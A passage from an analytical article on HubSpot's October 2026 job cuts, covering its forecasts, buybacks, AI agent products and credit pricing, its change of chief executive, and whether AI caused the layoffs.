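Panigrahi also questioned the forecast that net revenue retention would be flat for the year. Bueker defended it, saying retention had been flat so far and tended to be higher in the second half. By November, HubSpot expected retention to fall by about two points.

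Samad Samana of Jefferies asked whether HubSpot needed to make "more aggressive moves" and mentioned a change to its terms of service that the company had reversed. Rangan repeated what she had said about the April changes and cautious customers, but did not mention the terms of service or any plan to cut jobs. HubSpot announced the cuts two months later.

In answer to the final question, Bueker said the pressure had been about the same at the beginning and end of the quarter and had continued into July, which gave some support to the pessimists.

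### The outlook

With its third-quarter results, HubSpot forecast fourth-quarter revenue of $945 million to $947 million, up 12% from a year earlier both in dollars and in constant currency, according to AlphaSense's *HubSpot Inc Earnings*. That would be slightly less than its third-quarter revenue.

The fourth-quarter forecast is probably cautious. HubSpot beat its third-quarter forecast by about 2.5%, and if it did the same again, growth would be nearly 15%. But HubSpot's expectations for the fourth quarter had fallen since August, when its full-year forecast implied fourth-quarter revenue of about $965 million, $19 million more than it forecast in November. The drop was easy to miss because HubSpot raised its full-year forecast in November, but only by about $4 million, even though third-quarter revenue had been $23 million higher than expected.

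HubSpot's forecast for net new ARR was a clearer warning. In August the company expected net new ARR to grow in 2026, though more slowly than revenue, but by November it expected a decline. This meant total ARR would still rise, but by fewer dollars than in 2025. Revenue growth follows ARR growth with a delay, so revenue is likely to grow more slowly in 2027. Management also expected the pressure on demand to last into that year.

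HubSpot gave these forecasts a month after announcing the layoffs, which could have caused some of the weakness. Salespeople who have lost colleagues or taken over unfamiliar accounts may sell less for a while. But the slowdown had begun six months earlier. When the board met on 1 October, the third quarter had just ended, and the directors almost certainly knew that customer growth had slowed further.

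### Pressure from shareholders

Investors sold HubSpot's shares after good results at least three times in the year before the cuts. In November 2025 the company beat expectations for revenue and profit, but its shares plunged because of its forecast (SiliconANGLE, *HubSpot’s stock plummets on weak sales guidance and slowing growth*, 2025). The shares fell 11.9% after the first-quarter results in May 2026, according to Barchart, although HubSpot again beat expectations.

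The drop in August was larger. StockStory's *HubSpot’s (NYSE:HUBS) Q2 CY2026 Sales Beat Estimates But Stock Drops 20.2%* (2026) puts the price at $200 immediately after the announcement. Revenue had beaten analysts' estimates by 1.5%, but the forecast for the next quarter was 1.8% below them. Oppenheimer and Capital One both downgraded the shares the next day.

HubSpot's share price recovered slightly before the cuts. 24/7 Wall St.'s *HUBS Archives* lists it at $217.88 in late September, which valued the company at $11.2 billion. The shares had traded as high as $525 within the previous 12 months.

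A low share price causes problems for a company that pays employees partly in stock. To give an employee $100,000 of stock, HubSpot needs 250 shares at $400 each but about 455 at $220, and issuing more shares leaves existing shareholders with a smaller part of the company. Employees who received their shares at the higher price have also lost nearly half the value of that pay, and may be more likely to leave.

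In August, along with the weaker sales forecast, HubSpot said its non-GAAP operating margin would rise by another two to three percentage points in 2027, after a rise of about two points to 21% in 2026. At 2026 revenue, that increase would add roughly $75 million to $110 million to annual non-GAAP operating profit. Rangan attributed the expected improvement to the way HubSpot was changing as an "AI-first company".

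The promise is much harder to keep if sales grow slowly. If revenue grew by 18% in 2027, HubSpot could let costs rise by about 14% or 15% and still reach the target. If revenue grew by 12%, costs could rise by only 8% or 9%. HubSpot had therefore committed itself to tighter cost control two months before the layoffs, which is relevant to why it made them.

HubSpot also bought back $531.9 million of its own shares in the second quarter and more than $237 million in the third, bringing the total for the first nine months to nearly $1 billion. On 3 August the board authorised up to $1 billion more in buybacks over two years, though HubSpot doesn't have to spend it. Buybacks spread profit over fewer shares. In the second quarter, non-GAAP profit rose 40%, while profit per share rose 49%.

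HubSpot spent nearly twice as much on the buybacks as the roughly $510 million of free cash flow it generated in those nine months. As a result, its cash and investments fell from about $1.8 billion to $1.3 billion. A shortage of cash did not force it to cut the 660 jobs. The remaining $1.3 billion was still a comfortable reserve for a company with positive cash flow, and the buybacks cost more than 13 times the largest restructuring charge HubSpot expected.

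## What is HubSpot's AI strategy, and are customers buying it?

HubSpot wants to sell AI agents that do some of its customers' marketing, sales and support work, and to charge by the task. In the third quarter of 2026, 20% of Pro+ customers used the agents, up 11 percentage points since the start of the year, according to Byerly. But HubSpot has not said how much those customers pay for them, and a customer whose agents work well has a reason to buy fewer seats.

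### The products

Data Agent fills in the customer's database. A user writes a question, such as whether a restaurant has more than one branch, and the agent answers it for each record the user selects. HubSpot lists a price of 10 credits, or $0.10, per answer, so asking one question about 2,000 restaurants costs $200.

Prospecting Agent looks for signs that a company may be ready to buy, such as job postings, funding rounds or newly adopted technology, according to destinationCRM's *HubSport Launches Spring 2026 Release*. It then finds the people likely to be involved in the purchase, adds missing contacts from outside data providers and drafts an email to them. A kitchen equipment wholesaler might use it to spot a restaurant chain that is hiring chefs for a new branch.

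Customer Agent answers questions from the public, mainly by chat and email. A version that talks on the phone is in beta.

HubSpot's own users type a request to Breeze Assistant, and it builds a report, sets up an automation or starts one of the agents. HubSpot includes the assistant with ordinary seats and the free version.

HubSpot AEO (answer engine optimisation) tracks how often and how well a brand appears in AI chatbots' answers. The wholesaler might enter the question "Who sells good pizza ovens?", and HubSpot would put it to three AI engines every day. The basic allowance is 25 questions and 2,500 answers a month. HubSpot said early users got about 20% more visitors from AI tools than companies that had not optimised for them, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. Early users probably put more effort into marketing anyway, so the tool may account for only part of the difference. Like the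 customers it sells AEO to, HubSpot is losing visitors to chatbots.

Agent Builder, which HubSpot launched in July 2026, lets customers and Solutions Partners make their own agents. These can work inside HubSpot or in other software. One partner, SmartBug Media, built 20 agents for tasks such as sales research and writing content.

### One support ticket

Suppose a restaurant owner opens the chat window on the wholesaler's website on a Sunday evening because a new oven won't heat up. The wholesaler has connected Customer Agent to the chat and given it manuals, help articles and a returns policy. HubSpot's *Understand the customer agent*, a help page, explains how the agent deals with a conversation like this:

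1. The agent searches the wholesaler's material and replies with an answer and a link to its source. It can also take actions that the wholesaler has set up, such as booking a meeting.
2. If it can't find an answer, it asks the owner to rephrase the question or passes the conversation to a person.
3. It also hands over if the owner asks for a person or uses a phrase that the wholesaler has chosen as a trigger, such as "refund".
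4. If the agent has given a sourced answer or taken an action, and 72 hours pass after the owner's last message without a request for a person or a trigger phrase, HubSpot counts the conversation as resolved. It then charges 50 credits, or 50 cents.

The wholesaler decides whether the next available employee takes over immediately or someone follows up later. In both cases, only employees with a Sales or Service Seat can receive the conversation, according to HubSpot's *Set up and customize the customer agent's handoff process*. So however good the agent is, the wholesaler must keep at least one seat unless it is willing to leave some customers without an answer.

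HubSpot counts the conversation as resolved without the restaurant owner having to confirm that the oven works. It counts even if the linked article is useless and the owner gives up and phones a repair company. It also still counts if the owner complains on the fourth day, or if one of the wholesaler's employees noticed the problem and took over the chat without being asked.

In August HubSpot said Customer Agent resolved 72% of support tickets without escalating them to a person. If HubSpot uses its billing rule to calculate this rate, the share of problems the agent solves is probably lower. Customers also choose which conversations to give the agent, and many are likely to keep difficult ones away from it, so the rate doesn't mean the agent can do 72% of a support team's work.

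A cautious customer can also have the agent draft replies for employees to check and send. HubSpot doesn't charge credits for these drafts, so it earns usage fees only from customers who trust the agent to answer by itself.

### The September rebuild

An AI agent that answers from a company's records will make mistakes if the records are incomplete. If a salesperson promised a restaurant free installation over the phone and never wrote it down, the agent may tell the owner to pay for it. Small firms' records often have gaps like this because updating them is tedious.

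On 16 September 2026, three weeks before it announced the job cuts, HubSpot presented a rebuilt platform meant to fix this. *HubSpot rebuilds its CRM platform around contextual AI* (Gillin, 2026) describes a CRM that updates itself by capturing information from calls, emails and meetings. A new tool called Context Home scores how complete a company's information is and shows what is missing.

HubSpot also expanded Breeze Assistant, which can now take a user's goal, choose which agents to use and have them produce the proposal, report or campaign plan. Another new tool, Marketing Studio, flags problems such as leads nobody has followed up on, and the assistant can then plan a campaign to address them.

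HubSpot said businesses on its platform win 3.2 times more deals, but Gillin notes that it didn't explain how it calculated this. Businesses tend to buy a CRM when they are growing, so they might have won more deals anyway. The rebuild came two weeks before the third quarter ended, too late to have much effect on that quarter's figures.

### Credits, results and free trials

Each paid plan includes monthly credits. A customer with Service Hub Professional gets 3,000, enough for 60 resolved conversations. Unused credits expire at the end of the month. Customers who need more can buy them in advance or pay as they go, and they can set a spending limit.

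On 14 April 2026 HubSpot moved two agents to outcome-based pricing, which charges for results instead of access. Customer Agent had cost $1.00 for every conversation it handled, and now costs $0.50 for each one it resolves. At a 72% resolution rate, the price of 1,000 conversations fell from $1,000 to $360, so customers would have to use the agent nearly three times as much for HubSpot to earn the same amount.

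HubSpot used to charge a monthly fee for each contact a customer enrolled in Prospecting Agent. It now charges $1 for each person the agent recommends contacting. This fee is more loosely tied to results, because the customer pays whether or not the person replies. If one in 50 recommended leads buys something, the customer pays HubSpot $50 per sale.

HubSpot was following an industry trend in charging for results. *HubSpot Joins the Outcome-Based Pricing Revolution* (Fisher, 2026) lists Zendesk, Salesforce and Amazon's cloud business among the companies moving towards this model. HubSpot argued that it could charge this way because its agents have information about each customer's business and so perform consistently. The model puts some of the risk on HubSpot, which has to pay for the computing even when the agent fails.

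The free trials that began in April lasted 28 days, but by August HubSpot had shortened the Customer Agent trial to 14 days. Rangan said on HubSpot's August call that customers who buy one or two agents and see results adopt a third, fourth and fifth much faster. She also said trials had worked best with larger customers, who get help from HubSpot's staff and partners. Most of HubSpot's customers are small, so the company has since been trying to make the agents easier to set up without help.

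### Agents and seats

A hypothetical company has ten support employees and receives 5,000 tickets a month, or 500 per employee. It uses Service Hub Professional, which HubSpot's *Service Hub* price page lists at $90 per seat per month on annual billing, so its ten seats cost $10,800 a year.

The company then gives every ticket to Customer Agent, which resolves 72% of them, or 3,600 a month, using 180,000 credits. The plan includes 3,000, and the other 177,000 cost $1,770 a month at one cent each, or $21,240 a year, which almost triples HubSpot's revenue from the company. Paying annually for the credits would reduce their cost to $19,116.

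The employees now have 1,400 tickets to answer. At 500 each, the company needs three people instead of ten. If it cuts the other seven seats, HubSpot loses $7,560 a year but still earns more than twice what the company paid before it used the agent.

The result is very different for a company that also has ten employees but handles only 1,000 tickets a month, perhaps because its products are complicated and each ticket takes longer.

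| Yearly bill | 5,000 tickets a month | 1,000 tickets a month |
|---|---|---|
| Ten seats, no agent | $10,800 | $10,800 |
| Ten seats and the agent | $32,040 | $14,760 |
| Three seats and the agent | $24,480 | $7,200 |

The second company pays HubSpot a third less than before, although the agent works just as well. A seat costs as much as 180 resolved tickets, so HubSpot earns more only if the agent resolves more than about that many a month, or eight or nine per working day, for each seat the customer gives up. Teams that handle simple questions easily exceed this, but teams that handle complex ones may not.

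Both companies would probably keep more than three employees in practice, because the tickets left over are likely to be the hardest. Some customers may not cut any seats. Sesame HR, a software company with 400 employees, could respond to only 70% of its tickets before it used Customer Agent, Rangan said. The company now responds to all of them, and the agent fully resolves 60%. When the agent does work that nobody was doing, HubSpot earns fees without putting seats at risk.

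HubSpot's rivals face the same conflict between selling AI agents and charging by the seat. Intercom sells a support agent called Fin. Its head of pricing, cited by the investment firm Activant Capital, argued that if Fin shrinks a support team from 1,000 people to 200, a seller that charges by the seat loses revenue exactly when its product is most valuable.

The exchange is less attractive for HubSpot than it looks in the table, for two other reasons. A dollar of credits probably brings in less profit than a dollar of seats, because HubSpot pays for the computing behind every agent answer. The gains also come before the losses, because a customer starts paying for credits as soon as its trial ends and its allowance runs out, but on an annual plan it can't drop seats until renewal. Companies that adopted agents in mid-2026 may not cut seats until mid-2027, so continued seat growth in the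 third quarter is only weak evidence that agents won't reduce seats.

### Seats and credits in Europe

HubSpot is testing a pricing model that depends more on usage. It piloted the model in the Nordics and Benelux, then opened it to new customers across Europe, the Middle East and Africa, as Martech Notes' *HubSpot Launches Seats-and-Credits Pricing for New EMEA Customers* (2026) reported on 2 October.

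Under HubSpot's current terms for the new model's Professional plan, a full seat with marketing, sales and service tools starts at €100 a month, and a seat for employees who build automations and reports starts at €50. Customers get 10,000 credits a month. They no longer pay separately for the number of people they market to, but they do spend credits on many ordinary features that don't use AI:

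- Each marketing email costs 15 credits for the first 10,000 a month, and less after that.
- Each step in an automated workflow costs three credits at first, with similar discounts for volume.
- Each quote that a buyer accepts costs 100 credits.

The new model changes little for the support team with 5,000 tickets. Ten full seats and the same use of Customer Agent would cost €2,700 a month before any workflow charges, compared with $2,670 under the American prices. The change is much bigger for marketing. If the wholesaler has one marketer who sends 1,000 emails a month, those emails use 15,000 credits, more than its whole allowance.

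Byerly reports that customers in the pilots used two to three times as many credits as those in other regions. If the pilots charged credits for emails and workflows, as the current terms do, much of the difference could come from features that customers elsewhere use without credits, rather than from stronger demand for AI. Rangan said that HubSpot sold more Professional and Enterprise subscriptions in the pilots, at lower average prices, but she didn't give the amounts needed to judge whether this was a good trade. If prices fell by 20%, for example, HubSpot would need to sell 25% more to earn the same revenue.

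HubSpot has not set a date for moving existing customers to the new model. It plans to look at retention, new recurring revenue, and credit use before deciding on a wider launch.

### How many customers use the agents

HubSpot's own figures show use rising quickly from a low base.

| Measure | When | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Customers who had activated Prospecting Agent | August 2026 | almost 17,000, up 28% in a quarter |
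| Customers who had activated Data Agent | August 2026 | over 16,000, up 80% in a quarter |
| Customers with Customer Agent | August 2026 | over 10,000 |
| Customers who had activated Agent Builder's beta | August 2026 | over 2,700 |
| Pro+ customers using agents or Breeze Assistant | August 2026 | more than 55% |
| Pro+ customers using agents | Q3 2026 | 20% |
| Monthly credit use | Q3 2026 | nearly 2.5 times the level at the start of the year |

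HubSpot had more than 306,000 customers in August, so even Prospecting Agent had reached fewer than 6% of them. That understates its success a little, because only Pro+ customers can use the main agents. But a customer can also activate an agent and hardly use it.

The 55% figure is the least useful for judging demand. In August only a mid-teens percentage of Pro+ customers used agents, so most of the 55% must have used only Breeze Assistant, which comes with their seats. Huble's *70% OF HUBSPOT CUSTOMERS PLAN TO INCREASE AI SPEND* (2026) found that 66% of surveyed HubSpot customers used HubSpot's built-in AI. Huble is a consultancy with a stake in the subject, and customers who plan to spend more on AI may buy it from other companies.

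Customers seem most comfortable with agents whose mistakes stay inside the company. Rangan said that many start with Data Agent because only their own staff see its work, and that letting an agent talk to the public is a bigger step. This would explain why Data Agent was growing faster than Prospecting Agent. It also suggests that Customer Agent, which has the clearest potential to replace seats, will spread more slowly.

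The growth in credit use is better evidence than the activation counts, because customers spend credits only when an agent or another feature does something. It is also impressive because HubSpot halved the price of a resolved conversation, so each one now uses fewer credits. But when Eamon Coughlin, an analyst at Barclays, asked in August how much came from paid use and how much from bundled credits or trials, Rangan confirmed that the total included both the free monthly allowance and additional credits but didn't give a split.

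Sesame HR, one of the customers HubSpot chose to highlight, bought more than a million credits after its trial, which would cost $10,000 at list price. RentSpree, another, added 350,000 credits, worth $3,500. Rangan didn't say how long these credits would last. If RentSpree's lasted a year, they would be a useful addition for HubSpot, whose average customer pays about $11,800 a year. But these are success stories, and most customers still don't use agents at all.

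Agent trials grew by 64% from the second quarter to the third, but HubSpot earns nothing from a trial unless the customer later pays, and it has not published how many do. Overall revenue retention fell in the same quarter, so credits had not yet made up for weaker sales of its other products. In August, a Wolfe Research analyst asked when the agents would start to offset those weaknesses. Rangan replied that small and mid-sized businesses were still at an early stage with AI, and did not give a date.

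### Rival agents and customers' own

HubSpot could also persuade its customers to use agents and still lose the business to competitors. Some of these are AI-native companies, which built their products around language models from the start. A company that makes only a support agent can put all its engineers on it, while HubSpot has to keep improving six hubs. Rishi Jaluria of RBC asked Rangan whether these newer companies were making customers more hesitant to buy. She said HubSpot's market had always been competitive and that HubSpot was still winning large customers.

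Customers can also use general AI assistants or build their own agents. HubSpot made this easier in January 2026, when it let customers and partners set up their own connections to its server for the Model Context Protocol, a standard that lets AI models use outside data and tools (HubSpot, 2026). A salesperson at the wholesaler could then ask a general chatbot which deals need attention without opening HubSpot. The wholesaler would pay the chatbot's maker for that work and might eventually decide that fewer employees need full HubSpot seats.

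HubSpot replies that agents need its data, permissions and workflows to do useful work. Suppose the restaurant owner asks for a refund on the oven. The agent needs a record of what the restaurant bought and any earlier complaints, permission to see the order and issue the refund, and a rule for when a manager must approve it. Someone also needs to be able to check later what the agent did. HubSpot already has much of this, whereas a general chatbot starts with none of it.

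Rangan added that customers don't want ten agents from ten suppliers, because they would have ten unpredictable bills and no single place to see the results. HubSpot also chooses among AI models from different companies, which she said lets it do each job at the lowest cost. HubSpot charges about half as much per resolved conversation as Intercom does for Fin, which Activant Capital puts at $0.99.

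This is a strong argument for keeping a CRM, because moving years of records and rules to another system is slow and risky, and agents make good records more valuable. It is a weaker argument for buying HubSpot's agents, because an outside agent with the right connection can use much of the same data. Competitors can also cut their prices. HubSpot's database business therefore looks safer than its credit sales, but its strategy depends on those sales to replace revenue from seats that agents may eliminate.

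Agent Builder lets HubSpot earn money from agents it didn't design, since customers spend credits when they run them on its platform. That works only if customers choose to build agents there. For a small firm with no programmers, having the data, the approval rules and the agent in one product may be worth paying for. A larger firm that already pays for a general AI assistant has less reason to buy a second one from HubSpot, and HubSpot's trials have worked best with larger firms.

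## Why did HubSpot replace its chief executive five weeks later?

On 12 November 2026 HubSpot replaced Yamini Rangan with Brian Halligan, the co-founder who ran the company until 2021. It called the change a "refounding". Halligan told Bloomberg that the latest numbers "aren't great" and that HubSpot may have focused too much on short-term financial targets. He has not publicly said what he thinks of the 660 job cuts or whether he will change them.

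### The handover

HubSpot is also replacing its finance chief, Kate Bueker. Her successor, Karen Burgess, ran finance for Adobe's creativity and productivity software. Reuters gives the dates:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 12 November 2026 | Halligan becomes chief executive, and Rangan leaves the job and the board |
| 30 November 2026 | Burgess joins as executive vice president of finance |
| 1 December 2026 | Rangan's handover period ends |
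| 11 February 2027 | Bueker retires as finance chief, and Burgess succeeds her |
| 31 December 2027 | Bueker's advisory role ends |

Rangan had only 19 days to hand over, while Bueker has three months, followed by more than ten months as an adviser. Boards often act this quickly when they have lost confidence in a chief executive. But Halligan had been a director since 2005 and knew the company well, so a short handover would also have made sense if Rangan had chosen to go. HubSpot has not said whether she did.

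The change of finance chief probably took longer to arrange. Companies usually spend months filling that job, so HubSpot may well have started its search before announcing the cuts on 6 October.

Halligan's first term as chief executive ended after a snowmobile accident in March 2021. Rangan ran the company while he recovered, handling board meetings, an earnings call and important hiring, according to MediaPost's *HubSpot CEO Halligan Steps Down After 15 Years, Replaced By Rangan*. She took over permanently that September. Halligan later became an adviser at the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, where he coaches founders of fast-growing companies. In late November 2026, HubSpot's *Management* page still listed him in that role.

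### Halligan's explanation

Halligan's remark about the numbers probably referred to the falling number of new customers and the forecast of slower revenue growth, since HubSpot had just beaten its revenue forecast and raised its non-GAAP operating margin.

His more specific criticism, which Dina reports from the Bloomberg interview, was that HubSpot may have put short-term financial targets ahead of great products. The company's accounts partly support this. In the second quarter of 2026, HubSpot spent $226 million on research and development, or about 25% of revenue, down from about 31% a year earlier. It spent more than twice as much on buying back its own shares.

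That doesn't prove the products suffered. Engineers may get more done with AI coding tools, and HubSpot launched Agent Builder and a rebuilt CRM in the following three months. Customers had also become more cautious about spending on software in general, and better products might not have changed that.

Halligan shares responsibility for the choices he criticised. When Halligan became executive chairman in 2021, Fleishman wrote that Halligan would be closely involved in product and long-term strategy. He was still a director when the board authorised more buybacks in August 2026 and the job cuts on 1 October, though his votes are not public.

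Halligan also said he didn't want to see HubSpot "swallowed up by a private equity firm or shrink". Private equity firms buy companies, often with a lot of borrowed money, and usually try to make them more profitable before selling them. HubSpot had become a much cheaper target. By 11 November it was worth about $10 billion, roughly half its value at the start of the year and about 15 times its annual free cash flow. Halligan's comment suggests he thought a takeover was possible if growth kept slowing, though it doesn't show that anyone had made an offer.

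None of these reasons involves the job cuts. The cuts came five weeks before HubSpot replaced Rangan, but the third-quarter results came only eight days before, and the problems Halligan described had started months earlier. The timing is therefore poor evidence that HubSpot replaced her because of the cuts.

### Rangan's record

HubSpot grew quickly under Rangan. Its revenue nearly tripled in five years, growing about 23% a year on average, and its customer base more than doubled.

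But HubSpot's market value fell. In 2021 it passed $30 billion, or about $23 for every dollar of that year's revenue. By 11 November 2026 investors were paying less than $3 for each dollar of expected 2026 revenue. Rangan wasn't responsible for all of this fall. She took over near the peak of a boom in software shares, and any chief executive would have struggled to justify the 2021 price.

She had also moved early on AI. HubSpot had spent three to four months planning its 2023 products when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In January Rangan threw out the plan and told the company to "pivot", as she recounted in *The HubSpot AI Playbook* from SaaStr, which runs conferences for software companies. So HubSpot did not replace an AI sceptic with an enthusiast. Halligan may think Rangan built the wrong AI products or sold them badly, but he has not said so.

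Rangan and Halligan both have backgrounds in sales, so HubSpot was not simply replacing a sales executive with a product specialist. Rangan had worked in sales strategy at Workday and in several customer-facing roles at SAP, according to HubSpot's *Board of Directors* page. Halligan built up the Asian business of the software company PTC and was later vice president of sales at Groove Networks.

In the announcement, Rangan said of her successor, "Brian knows this company better than anyone," and added that she had tremendous confidence in his leadership. Departing chief executives nearly always say something similar, so her praise is little evidence of what she thought of the decision.

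### The share price

HubSpot's shares had lost about 45% of their value for the year when the company announced the job cuts in early October. By 11 November, the day before it announced the new chief executive, they had lost half, a further fall of about 9% from the early October price. The cuts did not restore investors' confidence, but they may not have caused the further fall either, since HubSpot also published its third-quarter results and a weak forecast in those five weeks. Bloomberg attributed the year's decline to slowing growth and fear that AI-native products would take HubSpot's customers.

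The shares rose about 6% on the news of Halligan's return, according to *HubSpot co-founder Brian Halligan returns as CEO as CFO prepares to retire* (Mullick, 2026). This would have taken the hypothetical share from $50 to $53, still slightly below its price before the cuts.

Some of the rise may have been relief that HubSpot did not issue another warning. Bad news sometimes follows the sudden replacement of a chief executive, but HubSpot reaffirmed its fourth-quarter and full-year forecasts the same day. Investors could also have been welcoming Halligan or the new finance chief.

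### The plan to rebuild HubSpot

The Agile Brand Guide's *HubSpot Brings Back Co-Founder Brian Halligan as CEO* (2026) reports that Halligan wants to rebuild HubSpot's product, culture and sales processes around AI. But Rangan had also spent 2026 describing HubSpot as an AI-first company.

A few days after his return, Halligan wrote that he and co-founder Dharmesh Shah were refounding HubSpot as the "Customer Harness Company" (Owen, 2026, *What HubSpot's Customer Harness refounding means for you*). AI developers use "harness" to mean the software that gives a language model data and tools and limits what it can do.

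If Halligan means the word in this sense, HubSpot would concentrate on the records, permissions and rules that agents need, whoever makes the underlying model. HubSpot was already making a similar case for its agents under Rangan, so the new name may be a smaller change than "refounding" implies.

The harder problem is how to charge for it. Owen says SaaStr now runs its business with three people and more than 20 AI agents. Its staff no longer log into its CRM, because the agents read and update the records directly. A company with three employees might need only three seats, which would cost $3,240 a year at HubSpot's list price for Sales Hub Professional, however much work its agents did.

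Charging for each action can raise customers' bills and discourage use. SaaStr's agents were calling one supplier's system about 35,000 times a day, and SaaStr's bill from that supplier rose by 40% in 2026. The agents learned to use the system as little as possible. SaaStr argues that software companies should cut the price of each action by 80%, because if a customer's agents then did 20 times as much, the customer would pay four times as much in total.

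Cutting prices looks less attractive once the supplier's costs are included. Suppose an action sells for $1.00 and costs the supplier $0.10 in computing. If the price drops to $0.20, the profit per action falls from $0.90 to $0.10. Usage then has to rise fivefold to maintain revenue, but ninefold to maintain profit. SaaStr is also an unusual customer, and most small businesses are far from handing their CRM over to agents. HubSpot therefore has to find prices that suit heavy users of agents without giving up too much revenue from everyone else.

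Burgess has experience of a similar change at Adobe, where she worked from 2002 to 2026. HubSpot says she helped transform Adobe's business model. Adobe used to sell its design software for a large one-off payment, then moved customers to subscriptions. Its revenue fell by about 8% in 2013 because new subscribers paid a little each month instead of hundreds of dollars at once. Revenue did not pass its 2012 level until 2015. Moving from seats to credits could also reduce HubSpot's revenue before increasing it. Credits are riskier than Adobe's subscriptions, though, because a customer can use fewer of them from one month to the next.

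A chief executive who expected such a dip would have good reason to play down short-term targets. HubSpot's reaffirmed forecasts run only to the end of 2026, so they don't commit Halligan to the higher operating margin that the company, under Rangan, promised for 2027. HubSpot usually gives its first forecast for the new year in February, around the time Burgess is due to take over.

Halligan had said he would explain his return and plans within days. On 30 November, Touil (2026) reported in *HubSpot Brings Back Brian Halligan as CEO for a Refounding* that HubSpot had still not announced any change to its products or prices.

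The company has continued to release agents that customers pay for with credits. Its "Inbound Agent", which works out which potential customers are worth a salesperson's time, was in public testing by 2 December, when Martech Notes published *HubSpot Puts Inbound Agent Into Public Beta With Credit Based Lead Qualification* (2026). HubSpot's staff had probably been working on it since before Halligan returned. Its release shows that he had not halted the existing product plan, but it is weak evidence of what he wants to build next.

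The executives who run the areas he wants to overhaul were also still in place in late November. HubSpot listed Duncan Lennox as head of product, Jon Dick as head of sales and customer success, and Helen Russell as head of personnel.

### The job cuts under Halligan

By early December HubSpot had not announced that it was widening, slowing or cancelling the October plan. Mullick mentions the cuts and the flatter structure alongside the change of chief executive, but does not quote Halligan on either. Halligan has not given any hiring targets.

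When he said he did not want to see HubSpot "shrink", he was most likely talking about the business as a whole, because he said it in the same sentence as his comment about private equity. A company can increase its revenue while employing fewer people, so his remark is not a promise to protect jobs.

The reaffirmed forecasts don't settle the matter either, because Halligan could have changed the number of job cuts considerably without having to change the forecasts. HubSpot's profit forecasts exclude severance, and salaries saved late in the year would make little difference to the 2026 total.

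Reversing the plan would have been difficult by the time Halligan took over. Many of the affected American employees could already have left, and HubSpot could already have started giving notice in Dublin. Halligan could still have rehired people or spared jobs in countries where consultation was continuing, but the plan would go ahead unless he stepped in. The cuts are therefore most likely continuing roughly as announced.

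HubSpot's workforce could still shrink or grow. If Halligan's new sales process lets more small firms buy and set up the software without help, HubSpot will need fewer salespeople. But he might hire more specialists to get AI agents working at larger customers. He could also move money from sales to product development and keep the total number of employees about the same.

If he widens the cuts and the extra cost is material, HubSpot will generally have to file another 8-K. It might not announce smaller changes until its fourth-quarter results, when investors can compare the actual restructuring charge with the October estimate.

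## Did AI cause the job cuts?

AI probably contributed to HubSpot's job cuts, but more by weakening the company's sales and adding to its costs than by doing the work of 660 people. HubSpot also had ordinary financial reasons to cut. It had laid off the same share of its workforce in January 2023, before it sold any AI agents.

### Five explanations

People who say that AI caused a layoff can mean different things, and each would show up differently in HubSpot's hiring and accounts.

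| Explanation | What else should be true |
|---|---|
| AI now does the work | The cuts fall mainly on jobs such as support and sales outreach, the work still gets done, and HubSpot doesn't refill the jobs |
| Money and roles are moving to AI products | HubSpot hires engineers and AI specialists, and its workforce recovers |
| Salaries are making way for AI bills | Computing costs rise quickly and use up much of what HubSpot saves on pay |
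| AI has weakened demand | The cuts follow a sales slowdown that AI helped to cause, and fall mainly on staff who win and set up new customers |
| AI washing | HubSpot would have made much the same cuts without AI, and most of the savings go to profit |

AI washing means presenting job cuts made for other reasons as a result of AI.

More than one of these explanations could be true. A company whose sales weaken might cut staff, spend some of the savings on AI and keep the rest as profit. A list of the 660 jobs would be the best evidence, but HubSpot has not published one, so the available evidence is its executives' statements, its accounts and the timing of the cuts.

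### Does AI now do the work?

On HubSpot's August call with investors, two months before the cuts, Yamini Rangan described the company in terms much like this explanation. She said AI was now part of how HubSpot built its products, sold them and ran the business. The company had reorganised into smaller teams working in six-week sprints, in which each team tries to finish a defined piece of work. "We're doing more with less," she said, and she pointed to rising operating margins as proof.

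In her October letter, which Stan quotes, Rangan said the decision to cut jobs "is not driven by AI-related efficiencies". That is hard to reconcile with the statement about doing more with less, which is roughly what efficiency means.

Rangan had a reason to play up AI's effect in August, when she was speaking to investors, who like to hear that AI is raising profits. She also had a reason to play it down in October, when she was speaking to employees who were about to lose colleagues and wouldn't want to hear that software had replaced them. An outright falsehood in an SEC filing would be legally risky, but a phrase as loose as "driven by" is hard to prove false.

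Both statements can still be true if AI has mainly reduced the number of people HubSpot needs to hire. Revenue grew by 19% in 2025. If the workforce had grown at the same rate, HubSpot would have ended that year with about 9,800 employees instead of 8,882. That difference of roughly 930 jobs is larger than the 660 it later cut. AI doesn't explain the whole difference, because software companies can usually add customers faster than staff. But a gradual gain in efficiency would probably reduce hiring before it led to job cuts. On this reading, Rangan was telling investors about slower hiring, and HubSpot cut existing jobs in October because it wanted fewer layers of managers and different skills.

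AI may have contributed to the cuts indirectly, by making smaller teams possible. Suppose AI lets five engineers do the work of ten. HubSpot could then split its staff into smaller groups that need less coordination, and later decide that it has too many managers. The managers would lose their jobs because of the flatter structure, but AI would have made that structure practical. Rangan's denial would be true of the decision itself but would omit this earlier cause.

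HubSpot uses AI in work its own employees do. Rangan said its salespeople used the company's AI features themselves, and that Prospecting Agent's messages got about as many replies as messages written by people. That could free time salespeople used to spend writing to strangers. But selling had also become more complicated. HubSpot was training its sales staff to explain what agents achieve, how credits work and what the ongoing cost would be. Buyers of ordinary software seldom needed to ask about these things.

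The company blog is a good place to look for signs that AI replaced workers, because language models write fluently and cheaply. The blog team switched to an "AI-first" writing process in June 2025. Jamie Juviler, the team's manager, says in HubSpot's *What actually happened when our blog went AI-first* that AI saved time in some parts of the process and added time in others. Juviler argues that the writers' skill still matters because a generic post won't beat the dozens or hundreds of others on the same subject.

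HubSpot updated the article on 19 October 2026, 13 days after it announced the layoffs, and Juviler still describes managing a team of writers. AI had changed the writers' jobs but had not eliminated all of them. This is only one team, though, and it may have shrunk. HubSpot also sells AI writing tools to marketers, who are more likely to buy them if the tools don't seem to threaten their jobs.

HubSpot's hiring is stronger evidence against the idea that AI is replacing its employees. The company probably added around 500 people in the first nine months of 2026, which would be odd if AI were quickly making staff unnecessary.

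A company with that problem can also shrink without paying severance, by not replacing people who leave. If one in ten employees leaves in a normal year, HubSpot could lose 660 people this way in eight or nine months. It chose instead to spend $65 million to $75 million on a restructuring. A layoff costs more than a hiring freeze, but it is faster and lets the company choose which jobs to remove. It therefore makes more sense for a company that wants a different structure, or lower costs by a particular date, than for one whose staff are slowly becoming more productive.

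### Is the money moving to AI products?

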